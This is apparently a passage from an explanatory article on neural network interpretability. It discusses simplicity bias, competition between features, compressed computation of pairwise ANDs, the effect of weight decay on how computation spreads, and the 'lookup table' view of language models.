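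Here $y_i$ is +1 or −1 for the two classes, $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's logit for example $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the stronger feature from growing as far, so the network also learns the weaker one and finds the curved boundary. In the softmax argument, large logits let a network add up imprecise contributions with little effect on the loss. This result fits poorly with that argument, because limiting the logits led the network to use both features.

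Separate parts can also compete for training when neither can replace the other. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) trained a two-layer network on two independent tasks, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. It describes a "Domino effect", in which some skills begin to develop just after others finish developing.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features predict the right label but differ in complexity. Each input in one dataset had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to identify the class. In the first coordinate, positive examples lay on one side of zero and negative examples on the other, so a single cut separated them. In each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. A network that used all 50 coordinates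 could have placed its boundary much further from the examples than one that used only one.

The team tested which features a network used by replacing a feature's values with values from random examples, which removed their information about the label. The network did no better than chance when the simple coordinate was scrambled, but scrambling the other 49 together had essentially no effect.

The result was the same for images with a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, and the networks used only the digit.

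Networks relied on the simple coordinate even when this made them less accurate. In another version, the team added noise to that coordinate so that a classifier using it alone could be right at most 95% of the time, while the complex coordinates still allowed perfect accuracy. Combining several separately trained networks did not reliably help. If each network relies on the same feature, their sum is closer to a set of copies than to an additive solution.

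The networks in these experiments tended to learn simple computations, which supports one half of Chughtai and colleagues' speculation, but they did not add up many of them, which counts against the other half.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because in most of these datasets one feature can solve the whole task. In the divisibility example, a network that only checks whether a number is even will get 4 wrong, which leaves an error that can train the second circuit. In factual recall, components that only promote countries leave a large loss that can train the subject heads. Gradients should therefore favour additive solutions most when no component is sufficient alone. But some remaining error isn't always enough. On the noisy dataset, the networks left 5% of cases unsolved instead of learning a harder feature.

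It is harder to say what counts as a feature in real datasets than in artificial ones, where it is easy. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make this point about the earlier evidence in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, and they give a general definition for networks with one hidden layer. Large language models are much deeper, and they train on text in which many weak clues help predict the next word.

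### When the task decides

In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained two-layer transformers to assign a point to one of two groups, after seeing labelled examples from both. In one task, the groups had different centres, so a straight boundary was best. In the other, they had the same centre but different spreads, so the network had to judge how far the point was from the centre.

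The networks seemed to handle the two tasks differently. When the centres differed, the outputs of first-layer heads already aligned with the direction of the final decision, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. When only the spread differed, the similarity stayed below 0.26, and the decision could be read only after the last layer. Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest that the heads contribute separately to the decision in the first task and work in sequence in the second.

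The paper presents this as a hypothesis because it measured correlations and did not intervene on the heads. Alignment with the decision also doesn't show that the heads work independently or differ in kind. The apparent vote reached 78.3% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the best possible method, while the sequential network came within about one percentage point of the best possible result. The first task may be harder to learn, since the network has to work out both where the groups lie and in which direction they differ.

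The second task also involves a sum, since the squared distance from the centre is the sum of one square per coordinate. The network may need its extra layer to compute the squares rather than to combine them.

### When the size of the network decides

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, studied what a network does when it has to compute more outputs than it has neurons. The network received 100 yes-or-no inputs and had to compute the AND of every pair, for a total of 4,950 outputs. In the main setting, three inputs were on at a time, and the network had 1,000 neurons.

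After training, every neuron contributed to every output, rather than each pair of inputs having its own neurons. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, one positive and one negative, apparently at random, so there are four types of neuron for any pair of inputs. The table shows how active each type is, using typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and ignoring the other inputs.

| Inputs on | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both weights negative | Combined output |
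|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network computes the AND by adding the first and last types, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4. No single type computes it alone. This resembles an additive solution that depends on cancellation. When both inputs are on, only one type is active. In the other cases, the middle types cancel false signals. The neurons within a type act as noisy copies, since the other inputs disturb each of them differently, and summing them averages out the disturbance.

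With ten or more inputs on at once, and especially with no more neurons than inputs, some networks stopped computing ANDs. Their output for each pair was roughly $0.4(v_1 + v_2)$, where each $v$ is 1 if the input is on. This is a plain sum without any interaction. The training weighted the cases of zero, one and two active inputs equally. For an output of the form $a(v_1 + v_2)$, the squared error is then proportional to

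$$a^2 + (1 - 2a)^2,$$

which is smallest at exactly $a = 0.4$. The purely additive circuit is therefore the best approximation available to a network that can't compute the AND, and Newgas calls it "degenerate". In this case, the network adds because it lacks the capacity for anything better.

### Weight decay

An earlier post about the same experiments, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, suggests that weight decay may encourage a network to spread a computation over many neurons. Ten weights of 0.1 together have a tenth of the penalty of one weight of 1. However, spreading the computation reduces the penalty only if each contribution depends on a single weight. The next table shows the smallest penalty for a total contribution of 1 when each path multiplies one, two or three weights.

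| Weights multiplied along each path | Penalty for one path | Penalty for ten equal paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 |

Weight decay alone is not a general reason to expect many circuits to contribute. Its penalty is the same for any number of contributing paths when each path has two weights, but when each has three, as in modular addition, the penalty is lowest with a single path.

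Each path in Newgas's network multiplies two weights. This calculation is neutral in that case, although many outputs share each neuron's input weights. The paper explains the spread differently. Using more neurons for each output makes each neuron noisier but averages over more of them, and an approximate calculation suggests that this lowers the error when few inputs are on.

### Language models as lookup tables

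Some people take the idea of many shallow circuits further and describe a language model as a giant lookup table. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) states this in terms of behaviour, claiming that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. A task's rarity should then predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. The paper's example is chmess, a version of chess with altered rules that is much rarer than chess but hardly more difficult.

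A deep circuit fitted to common tasks could fail on rare ones just as a shallow circuit could, so behaviour of this kind wouldn't reveal what happens inside the model.

According to the structural version of the view, training fills a model with a vast number of short circuits, and each input activates only a few of them. The circuits are short because the model has a limited number of layers, which limits the number of steps in one forward pass. There can be many of them because the layers are wide and circuits can share neurons, as the ANDs do in Newgas's network.

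*Circuits in Superposition 2* calculates how many small circuits one large network could contain if only a few are active at a time. The number grows in proportion to the large network's parameter count, and the small circuits can't have more parameters in total than the large network. By this reasoning, a network with a trillion parameters could hold at most a billion circuits of a thousand parameters each. The calculation is for networks built by hand, so it doesn't show that training packs circuits this way.

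A lookup table isn't necessarily additive either. If each input activates one entry that supplies the whole answer, the model works like the memorised list of multiples of 6. The table is additive only if several entries, such as one for the Colosseum and one for questions about countries, each supply part of the answer.

A lookup table whose entries are circuits can answer questions that appear nowhere in its training data, because even a shallow circuit can be general. The transformer that learned modular addition had only one layer, yet it could add pairs it had never seen. Critics object to the suggestion that a lookup table can only repeat what it has stored, and *Against LLM Reductionism* points to evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and represent the world in ways similar to ours.

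A model can also chain shallow circuits by writing text. Each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, which starts again at the first layer. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token carries at most about 16 bits, but later positions can also use attention to read the internal vectors at earlier positions, which hold far more information.

This second route doesn't remove the limit on depth, because a head in layer 20 can read only what earlier positions computed before layer 20. To use a result from the last layer, the model has to write it out as a token. The models that learned separate facts about invented couples and birthplaces had to write out a step like this to combine them.
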